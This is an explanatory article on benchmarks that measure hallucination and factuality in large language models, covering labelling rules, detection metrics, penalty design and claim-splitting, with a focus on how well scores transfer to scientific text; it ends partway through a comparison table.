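# Factuality and hallucination benchmarks for large language models, and how far their scores transfer to scientific text

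## What counts as a false claim and how the tests are built

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer requests in fluent prose. They sometimes write statements that are false or unsupported by the material they were supposed to draw on, which researchers call hallucinations. A factuality or hallucination benchmark is a set of questions or texts with a scoring rule that measures either how often a model produces such statements or how well a method detects them. Developers use the scores to compare models, and someone who wants a model to summarise papers or answer chemistry questions may use them to guess how far to trust it.

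Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define a hallucination as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". This definition includes two different standards, and a benchmark has to be built around one of them.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality means that a statement is true. Faithfulness means that it agrees with a given source, such as a document or a reference answer, whether or not the source is true. A summary that repeats a paper's mistaken result is therefore faithful but false, and correcting the mistake without comment would make it true but unfaithful.

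*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the target of the cancer drug sotorasib?" to show that a model can give different answers to identical instructions. The reference answer is "KRAS G12C", but the model can answer G12C on one attempt and G12D on the next. KRAS is a protein that drives the growth of many tumours. G12C is a mutant form of it with one changed building block, and G12D is a different mutant. The four possible replies below are labelled 1 for "hallucination" or 0 for "no hallucination".

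| Reply | Content | Faithfulness label | Factuality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C. | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| KRAS G12C, a mutant protein found in some lung cancers. | Correct, with a true addition | 1 | 0 |
| KRAS G12C. US regulators approved the drug in 2012. | Correct, with a false addition | 1 | 1 |
| KRAS G12D. | Wrong | 1 | 1 |

The labels follow two rules that Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote out formally. Let a be the model's answer, R the set of reference answers and c any single claim in a. Write R ⊨ c when the reference gives enough evidence for c, R ⊭ c when it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c when it contradicts c. Then:

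y_faith(a, R) = 1 if there is a claim c in a such that R ⊭ c; otherwise 0.

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if there is a claim c in a such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is verifiable and not true; otherwise 0.

An answer fails the faithfulness rule if it contains anything the reference does not support. It fails the factuality rule only if it contradicts the reference or gets a specific, checkable detail wrong. The reference "KRAS G12C" doesn't mention lung cancer, so the reply that adds this detail fails the faithfulness rule. It passes the factuality rule because the detail is true and doesn't contradict the reference. The two rules give the same result for the other three replies.

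Under the factuality rule, a false detail anywhere in a reply counts against it, even if the main answer is correct. "I am not sure" gets a 0 because it asserts nothing false, and so does a vague answer. A model that declined every question would therefore get a 0 on all of them. Human labellers judge what is true, and they consult outside sources when the reference does not settle the matter.

Older work sorts the same cases into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Alansari and Luqman's example of an extrinsic hallucination is a reply that correctly says Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be true, so an extrinsic hallucination is not necessarily false, although readers of benchmark papers could easily assume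 it is.

The right rule depends on the task. Even a true addition is an error in a summary of a clinical trial, because readers will assume the trial reported it. If the reference answer is only two words long, though, the faithfulness rule penalises a model for adding correct information.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as text that is inconsistent with either the model's input or its training data, rather than with the truth about the world. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 where the most recent Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games since, but it matches the training data and so does not count as a hallucination. The definition helps developers tell whether the model or its data is at fault. Outsiders can rarely apply it directly, because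 most developers do not fully disclose their training data (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025, *Facts Fade Fast*). Bang and colleagues therefore draw their questions from Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data of most advanced models. For scientific text, a worse drawback is that a model can repeat a finding overturned by later work without being counted as hallucinating.

### Kinds of test

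Some benchmarks have a model write text and then check what it wrote. Others test whether a detector can find the errors in finished text with known labels. A detector is any method that marks text as true or false, or as supported or unsupported. It may be a language model or a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. A model could write carefully and still miss an error planted in a text, so a score on one task is weak evidence about the other.

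Tests of a model's writing also differ in what the model may consult. In a closed-book test, it answers from memory. In a grounded test, a supplied document must support the answer. In a search-assisted test, the model can look things up. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran the same models through all three, and their ranking changed with the conditions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro from memory (76.4% to 63.2%) and with search (83.8% to 63.9%), but lower on grounded answers (69.0% to 74.2%). OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% with search and 36.2% on grounded answers, a difference that a single averaged "factuality score" would hide.

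Search can also make a test too easy to be useful. SimpleQA is a set of short questions, each with one indisputable answer. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with web search reaches 95.1% accuracy on it. To interpret a SimpleQA score, readers need to know whether search was on.

Detection tests also need a source of truth, and the choice matters a great deal for science. *SciVer* (2025) ties each claim to one paper, and experts mark the paragraphs, tables and charts that bear on it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests claims against the consensus of the field. It uses 718 claims from five databases that specialists maintain, for example that a particular object is a planet orbiting a particular star. The results suggest that one paper is a poor substitute for scientific consensus,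 even when an expert picks it. On the 406 claims from two of the molecular biology databases, a language model given one expert-chosen abstract as the reference matched the database's verdict in only 60.3% of cases. With five abstracts from an automatic search, the figure fell to 52.2%. The model often treated missing support as refutation, again confusing R ⊭ c with R ⊨ ¬c.

The unit of scoring also varies. HaluEval, a detection benchmark, requires one verdict on a whole answer. RAGTruth labels spans, or stretches of words, in answers that models wrote using retrieved documents. FActScore splits a long answer into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements, and reports the share that a reference source supports, so its result depends partly on how the answer is split. Spans are difficult to score because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov (2026),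 in *Mycelium*, scored one annotator's marks against the combined marks of the others, in cases where the annotator had marked a narrower stretch of the same text. For the same marks, the average score was 0.032 with exact matching and 0.605 with character overlap.

| Kind of test | Task | Source of truth | Unit scored | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, short | Answer a one-fact question from memory | Reference answer confirmed in Wikipedia | Whole answer | FACTS Parametric |
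| Closed-book, long | Write a passage from memory | A trusted reference source | Atomic claim | FActScore |
| Search-assisted | Answer with the help of web search | Reference answer | Whole answer | SimpleQA with search on |
| Grounded | Write a long answer from a supplied document | The document | Whole answer | FACTS Grounding |
| Abstention | Decline to describe something that does not exist | The benchmark's makers invented the thing | Whole answer | NonExistentRefusal, in *HalluLens* |
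| Detection, whole answer | Label a ready-made answer | Label attached when the answer was made | Whole answer | HaluEval |
| Detection, span | Mark the unsupported words | Retrieved documents | Span | RAGTruth |
| Claim against one paper | Decide whether the paper supports the claim | The paper | Single claim | *SciVer* |
| Claim against the literature | Decide whether the field accepts the claim | Expert databases | Single claim | ProClaim-eval, by Ai and colleagues |

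Detection benchmarks also differ in where their errors come from. Natural errors occur when a model or person is doing an ordinary task. Synthetic errors are made on purpose, by altering a true statement or asking a model for a false one. Belikova and Rykov add a semi-natural category, in which the model makes its own mistakes but the testers have set it up to fail, for instance by withholding a document it needs. Synthetic errors let testers choose which mistakes appear and how many, but a detector may learn to recognize traces of the procedure that produced them.

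### Measuring performance

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. Suppose also that a detector flags 100 of the 1,000 claims as false, and that 40 of the flagged claims are in fact false.

| | Flagged as false | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually false | 40 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 50 |
| Actually true | 60 (false positives, FP) | 890 (true negatives, TN) | 950 |
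| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means "false claim", because the detector looks for false claims. We can compare this detector with one that never flags anything.

| Measure | Formula | Working detector | Detector that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all claims | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.40 | undefined |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0 |
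| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.53 | 0 |
| MCC | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.54 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0.50 | 0 |

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, ranks the useless detector higher. That detector scores 95% only because 95% of the claims are true. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low unless both are reasonably high.

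F1 changes with the choice of positive class, a weakness that Chicco and Jurman (2020) discuss in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. If true claims are the positives, the working detector's F1 becomes 0.96 and the useless one's 0.97, so the useless detector again scores higher. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the correct labels. It runs from −1 to 1, has an expected value of 0 for coin-tossing, and is the same whichever class is positive. For a detector that always gives the same verdict, the formula yields 0/0, which Chicco and Jurman resolve to 0 by a limit argument.

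Many detectors give each claim a suspicion score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the score above which a claim is flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), at every threshold. The area under the curve, AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and an uninformative one has 0.5. Precision is on neither axis, although Farquhar and colleagues write that AUROC captures both precision and recall. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, count the absence of precision among the measure's main faults.

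The omission matters when a benchmark contains far more errors than ordinary text does. If the working detector were tested on 500 false and 500 true claims, with the same recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of about 6%, its precision would be 0.93. On the original 1,000 claims, of which 5% were false, its precision was 0.40, so most of its alarms were false. F1 would be 0.86 on the balanced set, compared with 0.53 on the original, and MCC would be 0.74, compared with 0.54. AUROC would be the same on both.

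Cohen's kappa usually measures how well two human labellers agree. In its formula, p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if both people labelled at random, each at their own usual rates. The worked example compares the detector's labels with the correct ones. There, p_o is 0.93 and p_e is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86, which gives a kappa of 0.50. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

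### Why scientific claims are harder to label

All these measures depend on correct labels, which are hard to get in science. Scientific claims carry conditions and hedges, and a sentence that drops them may be neither plainly true nor plainly false. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) describes annotators disagreeing over a claim that silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants, which doesn't say what the coatings are superior to. Scientific consensus also changes, so a label needs a date. Vladika and colleagues looked at 1,535 medical questions on which the Cochrane Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews of evidence, had published more than one review. The verdict had changed for 512 of them, a third. In 2011, for example, the evidence could not settle whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary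 infections in children, but by 2019 it suggested a small benefit.

It also needs an expert, and experts may not agree. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, gave five clinical experts the same ten trial abstracts for each of five health claims from Reddit. Kappa for the overall verdict was 0.124, which overstates the disagreement. The experts chose "no relevant abstracts" in 20 of their 25 verdicts, unanimously on three claims, and when one label is that common, chance alone produces agreement about two times in three, which kappa discounts. But the frequency of that label is itself a problem for test builders, because it means the retrieved trials did not bear on the claim. For instance, no trial had examined whether grapefruit interferes with a particular epilepsy drug. Agreement is higher on narrower questions. The general-knowledge answers that Valjakka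 and colleagues labelled for factuality gave a kappa of 0.808, and the experts behind *SciVer*, who only had to decide whether one given paper supported a claim, agreed on 94.0% of labels. However, the *SciVer* labels record faithfulness to a paper, and the paper may be wrong.

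## Testing short answers from memory

Short-answer tests, which are closed-book, avoid most of these disputes over labels by including only questions with one indisputable answer, usually a name, a date or a number. A grader, now usually another language model, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or, for replies such as "I don't know", not attempted. The separate mark is useful because a plain percentage of correct answers treats inventing a date the same as admitting ignorance, although inventing a date does more harm.

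Test builders also want hard questions, since they can't compare models using a test that every model passes. They usually try candidate questions on existing models and favour the ones those models get wrong. A score of 50% on such a test therefore means that the model got half of the questions wrong in a set chosen partly because earlier models failed on it, not that it is wrong about half of all facts.

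Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) built *TruthfulQA* in this way, with GPT-3 as the target model. Its 817 questions invite popular misconceptions. For example, a model that has picked up the myth from human writing will answer that people who crack their knuckles a lot get arthritis. Lin and colleagues tried a first batch of questions on GPT-3, dropped most of those it answered correctly, and then wrote more without testing them. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully and the best model 58%, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. Modern models have saturated it, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), and the wording of its multiple-choice options can give away the true one.

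SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, tests models on obscure facts instead of popular myths. It has 4,326 questions, and at least two people supplied a source for each answer. It quickly became an industry standard, but it has serious flaws. Some reference answers are wrong, and the question writers often repeated themselves. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

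### SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, cut the set to 1,000 questions. They recorded how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored after each step.

| Step | Questions removed | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 431 | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' crawlers | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0 |
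| Balance topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 145 | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Only 145 of the 3,326 discarded questions were dropped for conflicting sources or ambiguity. But correcting labels and grading raised the model's score from 54.0 to 58.4, so the original benchmark had been marking some good answers wrong. Removing the 73 easiest questions then reversed most of that gain, so the final score is close to the original only by coincidence. Neither score is a natural measure of how much the model knows.

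Choosing questions that particular models got wrong can also distort comparisons between models. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The selection probably caused at least part of GPT-4o's drop.

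Haas and colleagues also changed the grading rules. The original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure, but many of the reference answers now include an acceptable range. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts must still match exactly. A reply that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses.

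The grader also ignores anything beyond the direct answer, unless it contradicts the reference. Under that rule, it would mark the reply "KRAS G12C. US regulators approved the drug in 2012" as correct, even though the date is false. The rule is reasonable for testing whether a model knows one fact, but the score misses errors that would matter to someone reading the whole reply.

SimpleQA's main score is called F1, but it differs from the F1 used for detectors. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted questions. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and N questions in total, it simplifies to:

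F1 = 2c / (N + c + i)

An extra guess raises the expected F1 if its probability of being right, p, is more than half the current F1, because the guess adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2p to the numerator. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led with an F1 of 55.6%, would therefore gain on average from any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right. It attempted 98.9% of the questions.

By the same formula, GPT-5 scored far higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (52.3 against 28.3). GPT-5 answered 50.9% of the questions correctly and 43.7% incorrectly. Claude Opus 4 declined nearly two thirds of the questions, so it answered only 19.2% correctly and 16.3% incorrectly. When they did answer, the two models were about equally accurate (53.8% and 54.1%). Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and F1 cannot be adjusted to reflect that.

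As with the original SimpleQA, models that can search score nearly perfectly, so Haas and colleagues recommend the new set only for measuring memory. Someone whose model will always have search learns little from these scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that memory still matters because a model has to know what to search for. A model asked about MCP, for instance, shouldn't look up "Multi Client Persistence" when the user clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The argument is plausible and should apply to scientific abbreviations too, but the example doesn't measure how much memory improves search.

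### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to count wrong answers against a model. The first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics.

For *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an automated agent running on GPT-5 drew facts from authoritative sources, wrote questions about them, and revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" and discarded a question about the output of a copper mine at a given copper price. Automation makes the set easy to extend, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that relying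 on one model could favour related models, if the wording of the questions is more familiar to them.

The instructions tell the model under test that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then chooses among four marks, one more than in SimpleQA. For example, the reference answer for the energy content of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 24.8 is marked correct, 25 partially correct because it is not precise enough, 28.0 incorrect, and "I'm not certain" not attempted. The boundaries between marks are not always clear. The 2025 grader instructions treat 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference is 28.

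Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions. The benchmark has three measures:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong gets 0. For example, two models might each get 100 questions and give no partially correct answers.

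| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 30 | 6 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 54 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| SimpleQA's F1 | 63 | 55 |
| Net score | 30 | 34 |
| Hallucination rate | 30/40 = 75% | 6/60 = 10% |
| False answers as a share of all replies | 30% | 6% |
| False answers as a share of attempts | 33% | 13% |

Model A does better on accuracy and F1, and model B does better on net score. The difference between them looks much larger on hallucination rate than on the other measures. This rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer states something wrong instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Model A's hallucination rate is therefore 75%, even though only 30% of its answers are false.

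This means that a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more. If model A learned the answers to the 10 questions it had declined, it would have 70 right answers and the same 30 wrong ones, but its rate would rise from 75% to 100%. A model with 98 right answers and two wrong ones would also have a rate of 100%. The rate indicates how willing a model is to admit ignorance, but someone who wants to know how many errors to expect also needs the number of wrong answers.

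In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which works out to a wrong answer on about half of all questions. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this loophole, but no model came close to declining everything, and the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

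Models have improved a great deal since. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 33 on the leaderboard that Artificial Analysis kept for the original questions. In October 2026 the company launched version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published with the first version, corrected others that were ambiguous or mistaken, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so comparing old and new scores would understate their progress.

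The newest scores appear on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October. The leaderboard doesn't date individual results. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

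Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon resemble the pair in the worked example. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and rate imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious. Its rate is 4% and its net score is outside the top three, so it can't have answered even half of the questions correctly.

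Benchmark builders keep most questions private because developers might otherwise train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1. The correlation was 0.991, and public scores were an average of 0.2 points lower. The public questions should therefore give a good estimate of a model's overall score. But the company made the comparison at launch, when developers had had little or no time to train on the new public questions, so it is much stronger evidence that the public sample was representative than that it will stay uncontaminated.

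The available results for science and health mostly show how models rank. In the first version, xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, although Claude 4.1 Opus led overall. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science and sixteenth overall. The best model overall may therefore not be the best choice for a laboratory. The version 1.1 leaderboard colours each domain from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, which helps in choosing between models but doesn't show how often the best one is wrong about science. Running the public questions won't settle this either. Jackson and colleagues warned that the 600 in the first version were too few for reliable results by domain.

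### Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, but the size of that penalty is arbitrary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary accuracy scores encourage models to guess when unsure, as a multiple-choice exam without negative marking encourages students to guess. They propose choosing the minimum confidence a model should have before it answers, calculating the matching penalty, and stating both in the instructions.

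Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p > k / (1 + k). To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence t, set k / (1 + k) equal to t and solve for k:

k = t / (1 − t)

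The table applies several penalties to models A and B.

| Penalty k | Guessing pays above | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 45 | 37 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 34 |
| 3 | 75% | −30 | 22 |
| 9 | 90% | −210 | −14 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises a model's score on average, even when the guess is very unlikely to be right. With a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience, guessing helps only when the answer has a better than 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of 9, even the cautious model B would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

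The ranking of A and B reverses at a penalty of about 0.83, so which model ranks higher depends on the penalty chosen. The same is true of real models. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point, which would put Claude Fable 5.1 about level with Gemini 4 Carbon instead of eight points behind. The penalty should depend on how the model will be used. A low penalty is sensible if answers are easy to check and a missing one causes serious problems. The penalty should be much higher if a wrong value might enter a dosing table unnoticed.

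This derivation assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. Under a penalty of 3, it will give those answers and lose an average of 0.6 points on each, whereas abstaining would score zero. The derivation also assumes that the model is told the penalty. The AA-Omniscience instructions state that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not by how much. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% confident is therefore following them reasonably, but it misses points it could have gained under a threshold of 50%.

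### Asking the same question again

AA-Omniscience tests each model on each question only once, although the answer can change between attempts. Jackson and colleagues justified this by running a sample of models ten times and finding that their overall scores hardly changed. A steady overall score doesn't show that individual answers are steady, because a model could miss a different 30 questions out of 100 on each run.

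Two measures help separate these cases. Pass@4 is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in four attempts, and pass^4 is the share that it gets right all four times. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If its errors are random, its pass@4 is almost exactly 100% and its pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. If it gets the same 3% of questions wrong every time, both measures are 97%. Repeating a question can expose random errors, such as a model's changing answers about the target of sotorasib, but not errors that the model makes every time.

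*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 24 November 2026) tests consistency in this way, on questions that most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam's 544 prompts come in families of four closely related variants. The builders kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, so this is another test selected against existing models.

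The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed on every variant in a family across repeated attempts. The top five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). For the weakest model, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 was 80.1 percentage points.

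These numbers shouldn't be applied to factual questions. More than half of the prompts include an image, and Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. The exam tests skills such as counting and following instructions, so a model might be much more or much less consistent when it recalls the melting point of a compound. A test builder could still use the same method for science, putting each question to a model four times, in four different wordings, and reporting the share of questions it gets right every time alongside the average.

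### What short answers leave out of scientific prose

Even a consistent, well-graded score covers a narrow part of scientific writing. Each question must have one indisputable answer, which excludes contested claims and claims that hold only under certain conditions, both of which are common in papers. The filter for ambiguity would also remove incomplete comparisons, such as the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" coatings. A science question in such a set may also have little to do with science. SimpleQA Verified includes one about where the mycologist David Hibbett took his first degree, which a model could answer without knowing anything about fungi. The questions also require little reasoning, and Haas and colleagues classified only 3.7% of theirs as requiring any.

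Hedges also count for little in grading. Under the SimpleQA Verified rules, a right answer followed by "but I'm not sure" gets the same mark as a confident one. In a paper, changing "may reduce mortality" to "reduces mortality" can make a true claim false.

Abstention also works differently in prose. On a short-answer test, the model either answers each question or declines. When it writes a paragraph, it selects which claims to make, and being cautious means leaving a claim out or weakening it. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" to a direct question may still fill a paragraph with details it would have declined to give if asked for each one separately.

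Jackson and colleagues quote one question about how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult males. The answer is a single number, but a surgeon reading a paragraph on the same subject would also need the names of the arteries, their positions and how much they vary between patients. A model could give the right number and get all of these wrong.

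## Testing long answers and answers based on documents

A paragraph about the arteries of the pelvis might contain twenty statements, some true and some false, so a single mark for the whole paragraph would hide most of what a reader needs to know. Tests of long answers therefore usually check one claim at a time. Suppose a model writes: "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C. US regulators approved it in 2012 for some lung cancers." A checking program, which calls a language model at most of the steps, would do the following:

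1. Split the answer into atomic claims. Here there are three: what the drug targets, when regulators approved it, and for which disease.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It" becomes "sotorasib".
3. Find evidence for each claim, in a fixed source or through a search engine.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts. Only the date is wrong, so the simplest score is two out of three, or 67%.

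### Splitting a scientific sentence

Splitting helps to locate an error. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with abstracts to check them against. The sentence is about APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, in neurons grown from reprogrammed adult cells. It states that APOE4 increases the production of one protein, amyloid-beta, and the chemical modification of another, tau, and that this causes a type of neuron called a GABA neuron to degenerate. A second version has "delaying" in place of "causing". A checker that read each sentence whole accepted both versions, although they contradict each other. *CREDENCE* then split the sentence into three claims:

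- APOE4 expression increases amyloid-beta production.
- APOE4 expression increases tau phosphorylation.
- APOE4 expression causes (or delays) GABA neuron degeneration.

After the split, the checker gave the two versions of the last claim different verdicts.

But the split also dropped the condition that these were neurons grown from reprogrammed cells. Suppose APOE4 increases amyloid-beta in human neurons grown this way but not in mouse neurons. The shortened claim would then be false as a general statement, even though the original sentence was true. A search for the shortened claim might return the mouse results, and the checker would mark a correct answer wrong. A false claim could pass just as easily if a model wrongly extended a result from cell cultures to patients and the split removed "in patients".

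The split also changed the causal claim. In the original sentence, changes in the two proteins lead to the degeneration, but the last claim in the list mentions only APOE4. Evidence for each part of a sentence doesn't establish how the parts are connected.

Some newer methods try to prevent these losses. *MedScore* (2025), a method for checking medical answers, treats a claim that has lost its condition or modifier as an extraction error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model identify causes, conditions and comparisons before splitting the text. *MedSNIP* (2026) uses different rules for different kinds of text, so a list of three side effects becomes three claims, but a causal chain in a clinical case stays whole.

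Longer claims are harder to verify, and a single wrong detail makes the whole claim false. If only the last part of the APOE4 sentence is false, the sentence scores 0 out of 1 when kept whole and 2 out of 3 when split. Longer claims are still usually safer for scientific text, because a person can review a claim that the checker couldn't settle, but nobody is likely to notice a confident verdict on a claim that the model never made.

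### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied claim-by-claim checking to biographies, which are full of specific and mostly undisputed statements. For a single answer,

f = claims that the source supports / all claims in the answer

and a model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers. The source was Wikipedia. Annotators checked biographies of 183 people, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

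Those models are long obsolete, but two patterns in the results still matter for test design. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and all three models made more errors later in their answers. A test that covered only famous people or checked only the opening sentences would have overstated the models' accuracy.

The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for birthplaces and careers but much less so for research papers, which often report conflicting results and in which a wrong dose matters more than a wrong publication year.

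Min and colleagues also automated the checking. The best automatic versions came within two points of the human scores, but agreement on the overall score is a lenient standard because wrongly accepted claims cancel out wrongly rejected ones. Labelling InstructGPT's claims by tossing a coin would have given a score only 7.5 points from the human one.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so in principle it can check answers on any subject. They tested models with LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. SAFE rewrites vague references, such as "he", so that each claim can be searched on its own, and then discards claims that it judges irrelevant to the question. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found this filter unreliable. It removed 11% of 211 claims from five texts, and more than half of the removed claims were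 relevant. *VERISCORE* also pointed out that Wei and colleagues had measured SAFE's accuracy only on the biographies from FActScore, which left its accuracy on other topics unknown.

Their own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, opinions and fiction. A verifiable claim describes one event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as its time and place, so the APOE4 claims would in principle keep their condition. The program searches Google for each claim, and a model reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Three people compared claim lists from the two methods and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

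| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | All | All that pass a relevance filter | Only verifiable ones |
| Evidence | The person's Wikipedia article | Google Search | Google Search |
| Treatment of length | Ignores it | Rewards supported claims up to a target number | Same, with a target set for each kind of text |

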